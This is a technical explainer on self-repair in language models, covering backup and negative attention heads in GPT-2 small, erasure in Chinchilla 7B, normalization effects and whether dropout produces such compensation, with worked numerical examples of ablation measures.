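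OpenAI's published model code, of which DagsHub hosts a copy, has no dropout in its attention and MLP functions, apparently because it was written to run the finished model rather than to train it. The location of the dropout therefore has to be inferred from other sources. One is OpenAI's description of GPT, the model that GPT-2 scaled up. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, report "residual, embedding, and attention dropouts" at a rate of 0.1. The other is a widely used reimplementation of GPT-2 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its documentation page, Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, lists the same three kinds, each with a default rate of 0.1, and Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2* shows where they act:

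- Embedding dropout zeroes single numbers in the lists that represent the input tokens, before the first layer.
- Attention dropout zeroes single attention weights, such as the weight that one head at "to" gives to "Mary".
- Residual dropout zeroes single numbers in the output of each attention layer and each MLP, just before that output joins the residual stream.

The code also includes an option for switching off whole heads, but it is separate from dropout and off by default.

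Residual dropout can't remove just one head's output, because it acts after the layer has combined its 12 heads into one list of 768 numbers. It zeroes about 77 of those numbers, and each zero deletes a little of what every head in the layer contributed. This favors spreading the signal for "Mary" over many of the 768 numbers, but it doesn't favor keeping a backup head.

Attention dropout does act on heads separately, but it would have to zero all of a head's attention weights to silence it. Each head has 14 tokens to attend to at the final "to" of the example sentence, so this would happen there about once in 10¹⁴ passes. It is likely only at the start of a text, where a head has one or two tokens to attend to. GPT-2 was therefore not trained to work without whole heads in anything like the way Wang and colleagues removed them.

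However, a name mover's contribution to this task depends mostly on a single weight, the one it gives to "Mary". Attention dropout zeroes that weight in one training pass out of ten, and the head then passes on almost nothing about Mary. With three name movers and independent masks, the effects on a sentence like this would be:

| Name movers that lose the weight on "Mary" | Share of training passes |
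|---|---|
| None | 72.9% |
| One | 24.3% |
| Two | 2.7% |
| All three | 0.1% |

So in about a quarter of passes, at least one name mover fails even though dropout has not removed the head. This would favour a model with several name movers over a model with one, just as dropout favoured an even split between two units in the earlier calculation. It could also favour later heads that compensate when the name is missing. But the loss of all three name movers, the case Wang and colleagues tested, would happen in only one pass in a thousand.

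The dropout hypothesis could still be true in this weaker form. During training, dropout sometimes removed the particular connections that GPT-2's name movers use, though not whole heads. Testing the hypothesis would require matched models, like those proposed earlier, that differ only in attention dropout. Dropout can't be necessary for self-repair in general, though, since McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout.

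Wang and colleagues suggest that redundancy may also arise because parts with different jobs overlap on one narrow task. They think training is unlikely to produce two parts that are interchangeable everywhere. They also found some evidence that the heads have wider roles. When they gave the model a random string of tokens repeated once, most of the name movers, backups and negative heads affected its prediction of the next token. A backup head might therefore exist because of what it does in other text, and only look like a spare name mover in sentences about Mary and John.

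### Copy suppression

The negative heads are a clearer case of compensation by heads that have another job. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 in ordinary web text and found that it mainly prevents the model from repeating words too readily. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small favour "love", because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 then does the following:

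1. It picks up from the residual stream that the model is about to predict "love".
2. It attends back to the earlier "love" in the text.
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more room for "war".

The head's weights fit this description. For about 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head did except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

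In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers make "Mary" the leading prediction. The negative heads suppress "Mary" because it is strongly predicted and appears earlier in the text, even though it is the right answer here. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction, so the negative heads suppress it less. This restores part of the lost logit difference without any head having learned to replace the name movers.

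McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing only the input that the negative heads received from the name movers, using the name movers' output from a sentence about unrelated people. Both negative heads had attended more to "Mary" than to the first "John". After the replacement, this difference in attention weight almost disappeared, falling to 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10.

This explains why a negative head would stop opposing the right name, but it doesn't obviously explain why one would start to favour it, as Wang and colleagues saw in head 10.7. That head may have begun to suppress "John" instead.

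Copy suppression doesn't seem to require dropout. McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of it in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. The weaker effect can't be attributed to the missing dropout, because the Pythia models also differ from GPT-2 in using separate weights for reading tokens in and for producing logits. The published version of the paper, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), reports such heads in Meta's larger Llama 2 models too, again in a weaker form.

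It isn't known why negative heads develop. McDougall and colleagues suggest that they may curb careless copying or reduce the model's overconfidence. Removing the direct contribution of head 10.7 turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Either benefit would apply to an undamaged model, so neither depends on components being removed during training.

### How much of the self-repair is copy suppression

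McDougall and colleagues estimate that the two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair in this task. To calculate this, they recorded what each component after the name movers contributed directly to the logit difference, both before the ablation (*x*) and after it (*y*). The share of component *c* is its own change divided by the sum of all the changes:

share of c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

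An invented example with three later heads shows how it works:

| Later head | Before | After | Change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head | −1.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | 50% |
| Backup head | 0.3 | 1.8 | +1.5 | 75% |
| Another head | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −25% |
| Total | −0.6 | 1.4 | +2.0 | 100% |

The negative head accounts for half of the repair because it works against the right answer less than before, even though it still does so. The third head reduced the repair, so its share is negative and the other two shares add up to more than 100%. A share of 39% is therefore a share of the net repair, and backup heads did not necessarily do exactly the other 61%.

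The paper is also not entirely clear about which heads were removed for this estimate. Its text refers to all three name movers, but the graph's caption refers only to those in layer 9, and the graph shows head 10.0 among the heads that responded. If head 10.0 was still in place, part of the remaining repair came from a name mover.

For the part of the self-repair that is copy suppression, the small effect of ablation isn't exactly a mistake. The name movers raise the logit of "Mary" and the negative heads lower it in response, so the name movers' net value to the model is smaller than their direct effect. Ablation is therefore a reasonable way to measure how much worse the model would do without the name movers, but a poor way to find where the name comes from.

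The negative heads can also hide each other's importance. If 10.7 fails to suppress a word, the word remains among the model's top predictions, and 11.10 then suppresses it more strongly. Ablations by Wang and colleagues show the same effect. In their isolated circuit, the logit difference was 3.13 without 11.10, 3.27 without 10.7 and 4.07 without either. They give two values for the intact circuit, 2.62 and about 3.10, but with either value, removing both heads raised the logit difference by more than the two single removals combined.

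### How the other backup heads differ

Backup heads and negative heads respond to the name movers in opposite ways, but both responses help the right name when the name movers are gone:

| Type of head | When the name movers copy "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | When the name movers are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends to "Mary" more | Lowers its logit | Suppresses "Mary" less |
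| Backup | Attends to "Mary" less | Raises its logit | Copies "Mary" more |

McDougall and colleagues found this pattern in the model's weights, without removing anything. For each of 141 names, they calculated how a name mover's output would affect the attention of later heads. The output increased the negative heads' attention to the name that the name mover had copied and reduced the backup heads' attention to it. In the intact model, the name movers therefore inhibit the backup heads, and removing the name movers ends this inhibition.

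It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues isolated the part of a name mover's output that raises the logit of "Mary" and varied how much of it later heads received. Negative heads attended more to "Mary" when they received more of it, although the rest of the output also mattered. The backup heads showed no such trend, so something else in the name movers' output must suppress them.

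This leaves open whether dropout produced the backup heads. A head that copies a name only when no other head has done so would be useful in a model where dropout sometimes cuts the name movers' connection to "Mary" during training. Such a head might be just as useful in a model trained without dropout, because copying the same name twice could make the model overconfident.

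## Self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a model trained without dropout

McGrath and colleagues found that in a language model trained without dropout, later layers made up for much of what an ablation removed. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout. The study did not compare the model with one trained with dropout, so it can't show whether dropout would have increased self-repair. Some of the compensation came from layers that had been lowering the score of the model's answer and lowered it less after the ablation, as the negative heads in GPT-2 small do.

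### Two measures of a layer's importance

Chinchilla 7B is a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, trained without dropout, stochastic depth or layer dropout. McGrath and colleagues gave it 1,209 unfinished factual statements from the Counterfact dataset. For example, the correct next word after "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" is "baseball".

They scored the model by the logit of the token it ranked highest in the intact run, minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary. Unlike the logit difference, this score doesn't compare that token with a competing wrong answer, so a layer that raises "baseball" and "football" equally counts as helping.

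They then measured the importance of each attention layer and MLP by its direct effect, which they calculated from the layer's output alone, and by its total effect, which they found by ablating the layer.

Each ablation removed a whole attention layer, which contains many heads, so it removed much more than a single name mover head in GPT-2 small. The researchers replaced the layer's output with its output on each of 15 alternative prompts and averaged the effects. They needed several prompts because the results were quite different from one prompt to another. Mean ablation would instead have averaged the outputs and inserted that average, which the layer may never produce.

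On most prompts and in most layers, the ablation gave the smaller of the two measurements. It should have given the larger one, because it removes what the layer adds to the answer and may also deprive later layers of information they need. Outside the late layers, the two measurements were also poorly correlated.

The early layers were an exception because ablating them disrupts so much else. The last few layers have little after them that could break or compensate, so their total effect is nearly the same as their direct effect.

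### Changes in the later layers

McGrath and colleagues recorded each later layer's direct effect before and after each ablation to find what was offsetting it. Any difference is a response to the ablation.

In one example, the researchers ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more to the answer than it had in the intact model. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They admit the name isn't quite accurate, since the model usually still performs worse after the ablation.

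The other attention layers barely changed. They may not have used what layer 18 had written, or layer 20 may have replaced the missing information as well as the missing contribution to the logit, making that information available to later layers. McGrath and colleagues note that only further experiments with several ablations at once could distinguish these explanations.

The MLPs responded differently. In the intact model, many late MLPs lowered the logit of the top token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When the researchers ablated an attention layer that had been raising that logit, the MLPs lowered it less. Erasure resembles copy suppression in GPT-2 small, but MLPs do it rather than attention heads.

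The rise in layer 20 doesn't prove that a head there began to supply the answer. A layer's contribution is the sum of its heads' contributions, so if layer 20 contained a negative head, the sum would also rise when that head suppressed the answer less. McGrath and colleagues didn't measure the heads separately, so their measurements can't distinguish a backup head from a negative one.

### Telling erasure from backup

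The toy model *y = x + f(x, u)*, in which *x* normally equals the input *u*, shows what a researcher has to measure to tell erasure from backup:

| Rule | *f* in the intact run | *f* when *x* is zero | Change in *f* | Output *y*, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: *f = −x* | −*u* | 0 | +*u* | 0 |
| Backup: *f* = 0 if *x = u*, otherwise *u* | 0 | *u* | +*u* | *u* |

The change in *f* is the same in both rows, so a researcher who records only how much the later parts changed cannot tell erasure from backup. The two cases differ before the ablation, when *f* was already cancelling *x* under erasure but contributing nothing under backup.

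An ablation effect of zero fairly summarizes the value of *x* to the model only under erasure. Under backup, it is misleading because the whole output came from *x*.

(McGrath and colleagues call only the backup rule "self-repair". *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* uses a measure that covers both.)

### The size of the compensation

To quantify the response, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in all the later layers. If *a* and *m* are the direct contributions of the later attention layers and MLPs in the intact model, and *a′* and *m′* are their contributions after the ablation, the compensatory effect is:

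CE = Σ (a′ − a) + Σ (m′ − m)

When the ablated part is an attention layer, the second sum includes the MLP in the same layer, because that MLP runs after the attention. If the ablation removes a contribution of size *D*, the score changes by roughly CE − *D*. Some invented numbers show how this works:

| Component | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated attention layer | 4.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 |
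| A later attention layer | 1.0 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Late MLPs | −3.0 | −1.4 | +1.6 |
| Everything else | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Score | 8.0 | 6.8 | −1.2 |

The compensatory effect is 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8, which is 70% of the 4.0 that the ablation removed. More than half of this effect comes from MLPs that still oppose the answer, but less strongly than before the ablation.

McGrath and colleagues calculated the compensatory effect for every layer and every prompt. The response was strongest for the middle layers, where later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At every layer past the thirteenth, the compensation was on average smaller than the loss.

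They also checked how well a layer's direct effect on a prompt predicted the compensation for losing it. The prediction was best at layer 23, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variance. That figure measures how predictably the compensation rose and fell with the size of the loss, not how much of the loss the model recovered. It could be just as high if the model recovered only a tenth of the loss.

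The paper attributes the 92% to the Hydra effect, but it also reports that almost all of the response at layer 23 came from the MLPs, so the figure mostly reflects reduced erasure. Later attention layers contributed much more when an earlier layer was ablated, but the balance had shifted towards the MLPs by layer 22. The most predictable compensation in Chinchilla 7B is therefore the kind that least resembles a backup taking over.

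Later layers restore a different share of the loss for different layers, so ablation can misrank layers as well as understate their importance. Suppose one layer contributes 4.0 to the score and the model recovers 70% of it, while another contributes 2.0 and the model recovers 20%. Ablating them lowers the score by 1.2 and 1.6 respectively, so the second layer looks more important although it contributes half as much. McGrath and colleagues came across the problem while planning automated ablation experiments, in which an algorithm would remove one component after another. An algorithm that chose components by total effect would misrank these two layers.

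Direct effects can also mislead. If late MLPs reliably undo part of what an attention layer writes, the layer's direct effect overstates its net contribution to the output. These MLPs are also hard to describe in terms of the text, because they respond to what the rest of the model is about to predict rather than to a particular kind of input.

That leaves the question of whether "baseball" should be attributed to the layer that supplied it or to the layers that would have supplied it if that layer were absent. McGrath and colleagues suggest approaching this question with Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality. Under a simple test of causation, something is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it, but this test fails whenever a backup exists. Halpern's theory also allows some other facts to be held at their actual values. Measuring a direct effect holds every other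 component in the model at its actual value.

### The claim to have disproved the dropout hypothesis

Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout caused the compensation in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues say that they "disprove" this, because Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout, also compensates. This single counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that self-repair *requires* dropout.

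Self-repair in Chinchilla 7B doesn't disprove the claim that dropout produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small, because two models could develop self-repair for different reasons. It also doesn't show that dropout has no effect on self-repair, since a version of Chinchilla 7B trained with dropout might have recovered more than 70% of the loss, or less.

The result makes the dropout hypothesis less compelling. If self-repair appears without dropout, something else can cause it, and that may have been enough to cause it in GPT-2 small too.

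The figures for GPT-2 small and Chinchilla 7B don't show how dropout affects self-repair, because they measure different things. GPT-2 small lost only 5% of its total logit difference when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, while Chinchilla 7B failed to recover about 30% of a single middle layer's contribution. The studies also removed different kinds of parts, used different replacement values and tested the models on different tasks.

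Researchers still suspect that dropout contributes to self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned a model on the task with two names and measured the self-repair of head 9.9, one of the name movers. The self-repair grew steadily during fine-tuning until it shifted abruptly. The researchers hypothesize that dropout and the strengthening of the existing circuit had increased the number of backup heads, but they say this needs further investigation. Repeating the fine-tuning without dropout would help test this and take fairly little compute.

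### GPT-Neo and the forum exchange

GPT-Neo is an openly available family of language models. One of them is about the same size as GPT-2 small, which makes it a closer comparison than Chinchilla 7B. GPT-Neo's self-repair came up in the comments on *a walkthrough of interpretability in the wild w authors*, an AI Alignment Forum post introducing a video discussion with three of the researchers behind the GPT-2 study.

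In an exchange that also appears in *All of Aryaman Arora's Comments + Replies*, Arora recalled that GPT-Neo was trained without dropout and thought dropout was responsible for backup heads. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, shared that intuition but pointed out that GPT-Neo seemed to have some backup heads anyway. Arthur Conmy, one of the researchers behind the GPT-2 study, then described experiments meant to answer the question. His "current impression" was that models trained without dropout still compensate, "just to a lesser extent".

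Conmy gave GPT-Neo ten random tokens followed by the same ten again. To predict the second half, a model can look back to the earlier copy of the current token and see what came next. Conmy found four heads in layer 6 that attended to that next token, a pattern known as induction, and ablated them:

| Heads removed | Effect on the model's error |
|---|---|
| 6.1 alone | Rises |
| 6.0, 6.6 or 6.11 | Falls |
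| 6.0, 6.6 and 6.11, with 6.1 already gone | Rises |

Heads 6.0, 6.6 and 6.11 therefore looked harmful while 6.1 was in place and useful after it was removed. Conmy guessed that the model uses their outputs differently when 6.1 is removed. All four heads are in the same layer, so removing one could not have changed the output of another. If Conmy's guess is right, the change happened in later layers that read their outputs.

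The experiment shows an interaction effect in a model trained without dropout, which supports the first half of Conmy's impression. It doesn't support "to a lesser extent", because Conmy gave no matching measurement for GPT-2. GPT-Neo also differs from GPT-2 in ways unrelated to dropout. Arora noted that reading predictions from its intermediate layers works much less well, and Nanda found that its token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens, all share a large constant offset. So even if a careful measurement found weaker self-repair in GPT-Neo, the difference couldn't be attributed to dropout alone.

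Arora was surprised by the backup heads and suggested that they might mainly serve other functions and only happen to be useful on this task. Wang and colleagues had suggested something similar. This explanation doesn't depend on dropout.

### Comparisons across model families

Two larger studies compared GPT-2 with newer models and made opposite guesses about dropout. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers one at a time from four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. They also swapped neighbouring layers. Most layers were surprisingly dispensable, but deleting the first was catastrophic, and the Pythia models also needed their last. Across these experiments, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy.

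GPT-2 tolerated the changes better than Pythia, which was trained without dropout. Lad and colleagues suspect that dropout gave GPT-2 more redundancy, but they also point out that GPT-2's layers are smaller, so each deletion removes less. Simply dividing parameters by layers gives about 31 million per layer for the largest GPT-2 (1.5 billion over 48 layers) and about 58 million for the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters (24 layers). GPT-2 Medium and the smallest Pythia model in the study make a fairer comparison, at about 15 and 17 million parameters per layer, but Pythia still runs attention and MLPs in parallel, while GPT-2 runs them in sequence.

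Lad and colleagues measured the models' predictions after each deletion but did not measure whether the remaining layers changed their contributions. Their result therefore concerns how well the models tolerate missing layers, and that tolerance could come from shared coding as easily as from self-repair.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, studied how layers affect one another in intact models. They used cosine similarity to compare what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In five of the seven model families they tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average was about −0.2, meaning that each layer partly reversed what the one before it had added. The reversal was strongest in the first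 two-thirds of the layers, whereas McGrath and colleagues found erasure in late MLPs.

To test whether one layer was reacting to the other, Patrawala and colleagues changed how much of the earlier layer's output the next layer received. When they doubled the amount, the next layer opposed it more. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer often added something in the same direction as the missing output, most strongly in early layers. This looks more like backup than just an end to the opposition. They caution that removing the output entirely puts the model in a state it never encounters in normal use, and that the response may come from a separate mechanism.

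Only the GPT-2 and Microsoft Phi families lacked this pattern. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively suggest that dropout may be the reason, because both designs include it after the attention layers and MLPs. This is plausible because if one layer writes something and the next cancels it, dropout will randomly delete parts of the cancellation and leave errors behind, so training with dropout may discourage the arrangement. But we can't tell from a model's design what dropout rate its developers used, and two families are too few to rule out other differences.

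If the suggestion is right, dropout could reduce one source of self-repair, the release of opposition between neighbouring layers, even if it encourages backups. A comparison that measured only total compensation might then find no difference between models with and without dropout, even though they compensated in different ways.

### Deleting layers from residual networks

Neural networks tolerated missing layers before large language models existed. The image classifiers that Veit and colleagues studied in 2016 tolerated the loss of a block, and also some shuffling of the blocks, which put late processing steps before early ones. Errors increased gradually with more shuffling. Lad and colleagues similarly found that swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model did less harm than deleting one.

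Veit and colleagues attribute this tolerance to the many short routes that a running sum creates. To test whether the long routes were needed, they trained another classifier using only 23 of its 54 blocks, chosen at random for each batch, which left it with mostly short routes. It misclassified 5.96% of images, compared with 6.10% for the classifier trained with all its blocks. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the full classifier evidently hadn't needed its long routes.

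The running sum can't fully explain the results in Chinchilla 7B. Veit and colleagues measured only errors, so a block whose deletion did no harm might have contributed very little. McGrath and colleagues measured contributions directly and found that removing some attention layers did much less harm than their large contributions to the answer would suggest. The running sum explains why the rest of the model could keep working without such a layer, but not why later layers changed their own contributions in a way that offset the loss.

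### Natural dropout and other explanations

McGrath and colleagues suggest that self-repair may benefit a model like Chinchilla 7B during training. It seems wasteful in normal use, when nobody removes layers and the capacity could be used for predicting text. But if the training algorithm occasionally damages a component while adjusting the weights, a model will perform better if its other components can compensate. Training would then tend to produce models that can repair themselves, much as dropout is supposed to. McGrath and colleagues call this "natural dropout".

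They stress that it is a conjecture and report no test of it. It would require components to fail often enough, and for long enough, to influence what the rest of the model learns. Attention dropout cuts a GPT-2 name mover's connection to the right name in one training pass out of ten, but nobody knows how often comparable failures occur in training without dropout.

Researchers could look for such failures in models with copies saved at many points in training, by finding components whose direct effect suddenly collapses and then checking whether self-repair increases. Patrawala and colleagues used saved copies of an open model, OLMo 7B, to follow the opposition between neighbouring layers. It was absent 5% of the way through training, had begun to appear by 21% and grew stronger from then on. This shows that the opposition is learned rather than built into the architecture, but it does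 not show that damage during training caused it.

Other explanations don't require anything to break. McGrath and colleagues mention one that others have proposed, superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* favours iterative inference, the idea that each layer moves the prediction a little closer to the right answer. If an early layer's contribution is missing, the prediction is further from that answer, and later layers may correct it more. Erasure, like copy suppression, may also be useful in an intact model, in which case the MLPs' response to an ablation would be a side effect of something they do on every input.

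## Single attention heads across ordinary text

Earlier work found self-repair in GPT-2 small using sentences built from 15 templates, and in Chinchilla 7B by removing whole attention layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed one attention head at a time while models read ordinary text. They found self-repair in every model family they tested, but the amount varied so much from token to token that no fixed correction could recover a head's contribution from the effect of ablating it. Some of the self-repair came from the normalization step just before the logits, which can offset part of the effect of removing a head even if no component has learned to act as a backup.

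### The self-repair score

The models were Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B, GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Llama-7B. The text came from the Pile, the collection that Pythia's developers used to train it. Rushing and Nanda ran a million tokens of it through the Pythia and GPT-2 models and fewer through Llama-7B. They tested each head in three steps:

1. Run the model normally. At each token, record the logit of the token that actually comes next, and the head's direct effect on that logit.
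2. Run the same text again with the head's output replaced by its output on unrelated text from the Pile, and let everything downstream respond.
3. Record the new logit of the same next token.

The self-repair score is the change in that logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect (DE):

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

An output taken from unrelated text has almost no direct effect on the right token, so ΔDE is usually close to the original direct effect with a minus sign in front. In the paper's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss. Other results for the same head would mean different things:

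| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | Nothing compensates |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | The repair exceeds the loss |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Later parts do worse without the head |

Rushing and Nanda call the last case downstream breakage rather than self-repair.

A typical head strongly promotes the next token only occasionally, so an average over all text would mostly measure noise. Each head's results were therefore averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

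The score measures only what a head adds to the logit directly. In GPT-2 small, the heads that reduce the name movers' attention to "John" affect the logit through other heads, and the score could miss a backup for heads like these. Rushing and Nanda describe this as a strong limitation.

### Models with and without dropout

The two GPT-2 models were trained with dropout, but the three Pythia models and apparently Llama-7B were not. The single-head results therefore add to the evidence from Chinchilla 7B that self-repair doesn't require dropout.

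Rushing and Nanda's graphs can't show whether dropout increases self-repair. Rushing and Nanda don't discuss dropout, and they measure self-repair in logits, so ablation removes more from a model whose heads have larger direct effects and leaves more to recover. The closest match is between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which both have 12 layers. But Pythia runs its attention and MLPs in parallel, so no MLP comes after the heads in its last layer, while GPT-2 has an MLP after its last-layer heads that could compensate for an ablated one. The two models were also trained on different text.

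### Partial and uneven repair

Averaged over many tokens, ablating a self-repaired head still lowered the correct token's logit, though by less than the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda find this somewhat reassuring for researchers who want to know which heads belong to a circuit. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large reduction in their measured effects may not change which ones stand out. If one head contributes 3.0 and the next 0.1, repairing 70% of the first still leaves an effect of 0.9. The risk of misjudging whether a head belongs is greater near the cutoff, because the model may repair the loss of one head much more than another.

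Rushing and Nanda picked four heads in Pythia-410M and plotted the results of ablating each one on 5,000 tokens. Two of the heads seemed to be self-repaired on average, but the amount of repair differed greatly between tokens. For the other two, the head's direct effect on a token hardly predicted how much the logit changed. One of these, head 20.14, often had a large direct effect, which suggests that later parts of the model may make up for nearly all of its loss.

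On some tokens, the repair was larger than the loss, so ablating a head that had been promoting the right token raised that token's logit. A researcher who tested the head on only a few such prompts could conclude that it was harmful.

Rushing and Nanda thought that removing single heads might give cleaner results than removing whole layers, as McGrath and colleagues did, but it did not. Researchers therefore can't infer what a particular head contributed to a particular prediction from an average such as the 70% repair in the middle layers of Chinchilla 7B.

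### How normalization offsets a loss

The final normalization step, called LayerNorm in GPT-2 and Pythia, divides the residual stream by a number *S* that is proportional to the stream's length. Llama uses a variant, RMSNorm, that does the same. The step keeps the stream at a standard size before the model converts it into logits, and it can repair a loss as follows:

1. Several components often push towards the same next token, so a head that strongly promotes that token tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream.
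2. The ablation replaces its output with one that points somewhere else, which makes the stream shorter.
3. The normalization step now divides by a smaller number, *S′*.
4. Everything left in the stream grows by a factor of *S/S′*, including what the other components contributed to the right token.

Suppose the stream has only two numbers, the other components add up to (3, 0), and the head adds (1, 0). The total is (4, 0), which has a length of 4. Replacing the head's output with (0, 1) changes the total to (3, 1), which has a length of about 3.16, so the other components' contribution is about 26% larger after normalization than it was before the replacement. If the head had originally added (0, −1), the length would have been about 3.16 before and after the replacement, and their contribution would not have grown.

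For a head with no other components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the logit:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

The first term is the growth of the original logit, and the second is the loss of the head's contribution, slightly magnified. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio *S/S′* is 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale repairs 0.19 of the 0.5 loss, or 38%, because it acts on the whole logit, of which the head contributes only a small part.

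This repair needs no learned backup, because no remaining component has to detect the loss or change its output. It also doesn't depend directly on dropout. Dropout might still increase it by encouraging more components to write the same information, since removing one would then shorten the residual stream more, but nobody has tested this in the models studied here.

### How often the scale changes

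Rushing and Nanda chose head 11.2 in the last layer of Pythia-160M as a clear example. (It has no connection with the GPT-2 small backup head of the same number.) On the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, they counted how often the ablation made *S* smaller:

| Replacement for the head's output | Share of tokens where *S* fell |
|---|---|
| Output from unrelated text | 90.66% |
| Average output | 98.75% |
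| Zero | 100% |

Zero probably comes out highest because it puts nothing back into the stream, whereas an unrelated output adds some length of its own.

They also zeroed another last-layer head in Pythia-160M. Since no attention layer or MLP comes after it, only the normalization could change in response. At some positions, the correct token's logit rose even though the head had been promoting that token. Normalization alone can therefore make a helpful head look harmful. The choice of replacement doesn't always matter this much. For one head in GPT-2 small, all three kinds of ablation changed the normalization scale by similar amounts.

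A researcher can prevent this repair by holding *S* at its normal value during the ablation, or reduce it by avoiding zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest both, as well as path patching.

The rescaling also matters less when comparing two tokens, because it multiplies the gap between their logits. A ratio of 1.02 adds only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.5. Normalization is therefore an unlikely explanation for the backup heads in GPT-2 small. In the invented example of heads A and B, removing A would cut the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.5 if nothing compensated. Normalization alone would have to nearly double everything in the stream to bring the difference back to 2.9, but ablating one last-layer head of Pythia-160M shortened the stream by only about 5%.

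Gong and colleagues tested this directly in GPT-2 small by fixing the scale in every normalization step, including those before each attention layer and MLP. They measured how much more damage removing a backup head caused once the three name movers were gone. About 81% of this increase remained with the scale fixed, so rescaling accounts for only a small part of it.

### The 30% estimate

To estimate how much normalization contributes, Rushing and Nanda divided each head's self-repair into three parts. They added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads, did the same for all later MLPs, and attributed the remainder to the final normalization. This remainder averaged around 30% in many layers. The paper's summary of findings presents that figure as a possible share of the self-repair, but the calculation divides by the head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of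 1.0 and the model repairs 0.6 of it, including 0.3 through normalization, then normalization has repaired 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the self-repair.

The number also depends on how Rushing and Nanda averaged the shares. On many tokens the remainder was larger than the whole direct effect, and a few extreme values would have dominated an ordinary average, so they counted any share below zero as 0% and any share above 100% as 100%. For example, shares of −200%, 0% and 200% average zero, but after this capping they average 33%. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their result could partly mean that normalization repairs more than the whole direct effect in 30% of cases. They treat the result as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise measurement.

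The amount of self-repair attributed to normalization also depends on how a direct effect is defined. Rushing and Nanda calculated direct effects with *S* fixed at its normal value, as most researchers do. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) instead subtracted each head's output from the final stream and recalculated the normalization. In GPT-2 small, the two methods differed by about 49% of the average direct effect. Under the second definition, zeroing a last-layer head in Pythia-160M would involve no self-repair, because the rescaling would be part of the head's direct effect.

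Baroni and colleagues also removed the problem by replacing the varying *S* with a constant in one normalization step after another, training the model briefly after each replacement to let it adjust. GPT-2 small predicted text only slightly worse afterwards, and the two ways of calculating direct effects agreed exactly. Any self-repair in such a model would have to come from its heads and MLPs.

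Attention can produce a similar repair without a backup. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so lowering one token's score shifts some of its weight to the other tokens. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that divides its attention equally between two tokens carrying the same information. Removing either token's score moves all the attention to the other and leaves the head's output unchanged. Only removing both scores changes the output. The components that direct the head towards one of those tokens may therefore look unimportant, even though the head relies on them.

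### Anti-erasure neurons

McGrath and colleagues had found that late MLPs lower the top token's logit less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda searched these MLPs for the neurons responsible. They call the effect anti-erasure, because the ablation removes both a contribution and the erasure that contribution caused.

Their main example was head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP. They ablated it, took the 2% of tokens where that MLP repaired the most, and, for each token, found the neuron that contributed most to the repair. In most cases, this neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP as a whole often strongly promoted the correct token, so a researcher who measured only the whole MLP would have missed that some of its neurons were erasing.

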